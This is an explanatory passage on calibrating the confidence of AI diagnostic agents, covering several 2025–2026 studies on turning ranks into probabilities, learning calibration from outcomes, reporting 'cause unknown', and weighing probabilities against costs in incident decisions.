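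Fitting ratings to past incidents is not yet standard in root-cause analysis. In November 2026, Seegers and colleagues still listed it as future work on their system for Volvo's trucks. They suggest using calibrated ratings to weight each agent's opinion, which might protect a well-supported hypothesis that only one agent found.

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses failures in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Fixed rules set a confidence label based on whether the tool calls worked and whether several sources agree. These rules replaced the model's own confidence, which was uncalibrated and changed from run to run. The software also rejects any report that lacks a minimum of evidence. For example, if a program keeps crashing, the agent must have looked at the program's state and its logs. If it hasn't, the software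 reports what is missing and the agent continues investigating.

ARGUS named the right cause for all ten faults in a small test, so there were no wrong diagnoses to show whether its labels separate right from wrong. Rules like the ones it uses to assign those labels are easy to audit, but they check only whether the agent collected evidence, not whether the evidence supports the cause.

### Turning ranks into probabilities

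If a model gives only a ranked list, a formula can assign a probability to each rank. Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *LAVA*, did this for verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about a death that no doctor certified. GPT-5 listed up to five possible causes of each death, with a confidence of high, medium or low. The formula then sets

probability of the cause ranked j = αⱼ

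probability of an unlisted cause = (1 − sum of the α weights) × (its share of deaths among the unlisted causes)

The weights can't increase down the list, and they add up to at most 1. Suppose they are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. The formula divides that 0.10 among the known causes not on the list, in proportion to the deaths they cause. If malaria is unlisted and accounts for 20% of those deaths, it gets 0.02.

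For each cause, a program compares the average probability over all the deaths with the cause's actual share of deaths in the training data. It chooses the weights that make the total difference as small as possible, and can use different weights for high, medium and low confidence.

The researchers measured how close the estimated shares were to the true ones on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect). For adults, reweighting raised GPT-5's average over six sites from 0.73 to 0.77, compared with 0.71 for a specialised statistical model. Accuracy improved at five sites but fell from 0.58 to 0.53 in Pemba, Tanzania. The weights for each site came from the other five, and causes of death in Pemba may have differed too much from those at the other sites.

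These results concern population totals. If a model swaps the causes of two deaths, one from malaria and one from a stroke, the totals are still right but both diagnoses are wrong. A weight of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean the first cause on the list is right half the time. The formula also left the ranking unchanged, so GPT-5's first choice was still right for only about 49% of adults.

An engineer could get similar weights for individual incidents by counting past results. Suppose that over 200 past incidents, an agent's first hypothesis was right 110 times, its second 30 times and its third 10 times, while the list missed the true cause 50 times. The three hypotheses on the next list would get probabilities of 0.55, 0.15 and 0.05, with 0.25 for "something else". The 0.55 would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or about 14 if there were only 50 past incidents. But every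 list would get the same four probabilities, however strong or weak the evidence was.

### Learning from runs that succeeded or failed

Two newer methods try to tell good runs from bad ones. The first, from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), ignores the agent's stated confidence and uses the probabilities of the tokens it wrote throughout the run. A program condenses these into 48 features, such as how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, and how high it was at the start and end. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then weights each feature and converts the total into a probability of success. It learned the weights from about 500 runs per set of tasks, with each run marked as a success or failure.

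The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the version of the method that drops unhelpful features.

| Tasks | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE (very hard questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On HLE, the method's calibration became excellent, but it was hardly better at separating successes from failures. It had probably learned mainly that the agent rarely succeeds on such questions.

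The weights don't always transfer to other tasks. When the researchers trained the method on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and applied it to HLE, its calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. Its AUROC was 0.645, the same as after training on HLE itself. The ratings still ranked the runs equally well, but they were useless as probabilities. An agent calibrated on configuration mistakes could have the same problem when it diagnoses network faults.

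Transfer between similar tasks worked better. Training on SimpleQA gave a calibration error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, slightly lower than the 0.082 from training on HotpotQA itself. Training on seven sets of tasks also gave a lower calibration error on an eighth, GAIA, than training on GAIA's own runs (0.118 against 0.142). But GAIA has only 165 tasks, and training on its own runs gave ratings that better separated successes from failures.

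Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, changes the agent itself. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in a text simulation. At every step, it stated an action and its confidence, c, that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, training rewarded each step's confidence by

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average, this reward is highest when the agent states the true probability. If the chance of success is 30%, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

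Hathidara trained four versions, each on 2,880 attempts, with small additions to this reward. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Much of the improvement came from a drop in average confidence, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. But the ratings also became more informative. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

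The trained agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second simulation, training did improve this, but only in the first few steps. If the same happened in diagnosis, the ratings would help an engineer decide which incidents to take over, but would not help them notice when the agent had gone wrong on an incident it can usually solve.

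The whole-run method needs far fewer marked runs, but it works only if the model's provider reveals token probabilities. Training on outcomes requires access to the model's weights and tasks that the agent can attempt thousands of times. Real outages don't repeat like that, although engineers could introduce faults into a test system. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each simulation, so it is unknown whether confidence learned on one kind of task carries over to another. Neither method's developers tested it on root causes, but PACE-LM's did. PACE-LM needs only the text of the proposed cause and a store of past incidents, so it is the easiest of the three to use with a commercial model.

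### Saying "cause unknown"

A system that withholds doubtful answers needs to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. A common approach is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between its answers as doubt, but a model that repeats one mistake will look certain. Sharma and colleagues tested this approach on published case reports with seven possible diagnoses. It was right 77% of the time, but the amount of disagreement barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.58).

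Their own method is closer to abduction because it starts from what one would observe if each diagnosis were true. The model writes descriptions of imaginary patients with each diagnosis, and a program compares these with the description of the real patient. A diagnosis becomes more probable when its imaginary patients resemble the real one. A doctor can also supply the prior. This method raised the AUROC to 0.92 and accuracy to 96%.

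Sharma and colleagues also tested the method on patients whose complaints matched none of the six listed diagnoses. It spread its probability almost evenly over the list, as it should when nothing fits. The test was fairly easy because complaints such as migraine were very different from listed conditions such as dengue. An even spread can also mean that several listed causes fit equally well, so it can't by itself show that the true cause is missing.

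A prompt may also help a system report that its records don't establish any cause. Ochi and Uchiyama (2026), in *Five Whys as an Epistemic-Honesty Scaffold for Multi-Agent LLM Analysis*, adapted a Toyota method of asking why a problem happened, then why that happened, and so on. Their agents had to explain changes in a factory's power consumption from data that didn't include the real causes, such as production schedules and operators' activity. After each round, a reviewer that couldn't see the data asked what in it supported the latest explanation.

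In one run, the agents blamed the surrounding temperature, a sudden change on a particular date and a switch between operating modes in turn. Each time, the reviewer's question led them to test the explanation and withdraw it. For example, the operating mode couldn't explain the fall in power consumption, because the factory's activity had stayed almost flat. In the final report, the agents concluded that the causes lay outside the data. In a matching run without the reviewer, they recommended a scheduling change but conceded that they would need other logs to confirm the cause.

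The researchers also counted contested claims, meaning claims that other claims in the analysis contradicted. These are averages over three runs:

| Analyst | Reviewer | Data | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Factory | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Factory | 10.3 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Factory | 15.0 | 19.7 |
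| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Factory | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Airline passengers | 7.0 | 3.7 |

On the factory data, Ochi and Uchiyama count a rise as an improvement, because no explanation deserved to be preferred over the others. The airline data had a growth trend and a seasonal pattern that the agents could find, and there the reviewer helped them settle their disagreements. The reviewer added nothing when Opus filled both roles, because Opus had concluded without help that the data couldn't prove a cause. A small open model also gained little, because it couldn't act on the reviewer's questions.

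These counts are weak evidence. Haiku without a reviewer averaged 5.3 contested claims in one comparison and 10.3 in another, a larger difference than any reviewer made. Run length may explain some of this difference, because each run without a reviewer had to match the length of its paired run with one. The reviewer's instructions also included the statement that the causes of such data often lie outside the data, and the researchers didn't try any other sceptical prompt. The question "Where is this in the data?" seems useful to add to an abductive prompt, but the benefit may have little to do with the Five Whys. A persistent reviewer might also lead a system to abandon a correct explanation.

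Sometimes the right answer is that nothing is wrong. In *Causely* (2026), a company's test of its own diagnostic product, an agent was asked to find the root cause of an incident that didn't exist. It blamed a restart that had happened 74 minutes earlier. When a tool could return "no active root cause", the agent had a basis for concluding that there was no incident. The company has an interest in the outcome, but other developers could easily add a similar result to their own tools.

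### Showing ranks instead of probabilities

A developer can avoid showing uncalibrated ratings as numbers. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic assistant for African clinics that runs offline on an ordinary laptop. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 8 of 10 test cases and in the top three in all 10, but its calibration error was 0.275, and its probabilities were least reliable for critical conditions.

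The researchers reasoned that "a probability printed beside a diagnosis will be read as a probability". Aletheia's interface therefore lists the diagnoses in order, each with a bar and a label for how severe the condition is. The assistant first suggests follow-up questions, then tests, and offers a likely diagnosis only after the clinician enters the test results.

Ten cases are too few to measure calibration, and they came from the same templates as most of the training data. Hiding the probabilities is still sensible because there is no evidence that they are reliable. However, the length of each bar is proportional to the hidden probability, so a clinician may assume that a bar twice as long means twice the probability. The staged design also depends on good advice about tests, but the advice matched the reference answer only 20% of the time, partly because the marking rejected reasonable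 alternatives.

Ranks are enough for choosing what to check first, but a clinician can't use them to judge whether a diagnosis is probable enough to start a risky treatment before the test results arrive.

### From a probability to a decision

For that kind of decision, the probability has to be weighed against the costs. Suppose that undoing the shop's recent code change takes the checkout offline for an hour and loses $6,000 in sales. If the change caused a connection leak, undoing it prevents $10,000 in further losses. If not, it prevents nothing. With p for the probability of a leak, the average gain is

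10,000 × p − 6,000

which is positive when p is above 0.6. In general, the threshold for acting is the cost of the action divided by the loss that it would prevent if the hypothesis were true.

The engineer could also test for a leak first. Suppose the test costs $1,500, including sales lost during the delay, and is always right. The engineer would then undo the change only if there was a leak, for an average gain of 4,000 × p − 1,500. The table compares the options at three probabilities. All the costs are invented.

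| Probability of a leak | Leave the change alone | Undo it now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0 | −$3,500 | −$500 | Leave it alone |
| 0.46 | $0 | −$1,400 | $340 | Test first |
| 0.90 | $0 | $3,000 | $2,100 | Undo it now |

The engineer should leave the change alone if the probability is below 0.375, test first if it is between 0.375 and 0.75, and undo the change without a test if it is above 0.75.

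In the checkout case, the probability of a leak rose to 0.46 after the payment provider's delay turned out to be normal. If an overconfident agent rated the leak 0.9 then, it would persuade the engineer to skip the test. The engineer would expect to gain $3,000 but would lose $1,400 on average, which is $1,740 worse than testing first.

A rough rating is good enough for a cheap action that is easy to reverse. If undoing the change cost only $500, the threshold would be 0.05, and the engineer should undo the change at either probability, so the same overconfidence would do no harm.

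The calculation also assumes that undoing the change always cures a leak. If it worked only 80% of the time, it would prevent $8,000 on average, and the threshold for acting when no test is available would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. So the engineer needs to know how likely the fix is to work as well as how likely the cause is. The six on-call engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed about ARGUS trusted its diagnoses but doubted its recommended fixes.

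A record of past ratings could prevent the $1,400 loss without changing the agent. If the record shows that hypotheses rated 0.9 have been true 46% of the time, the engineer can treat the next 0.9 as 0.46 and run the test.
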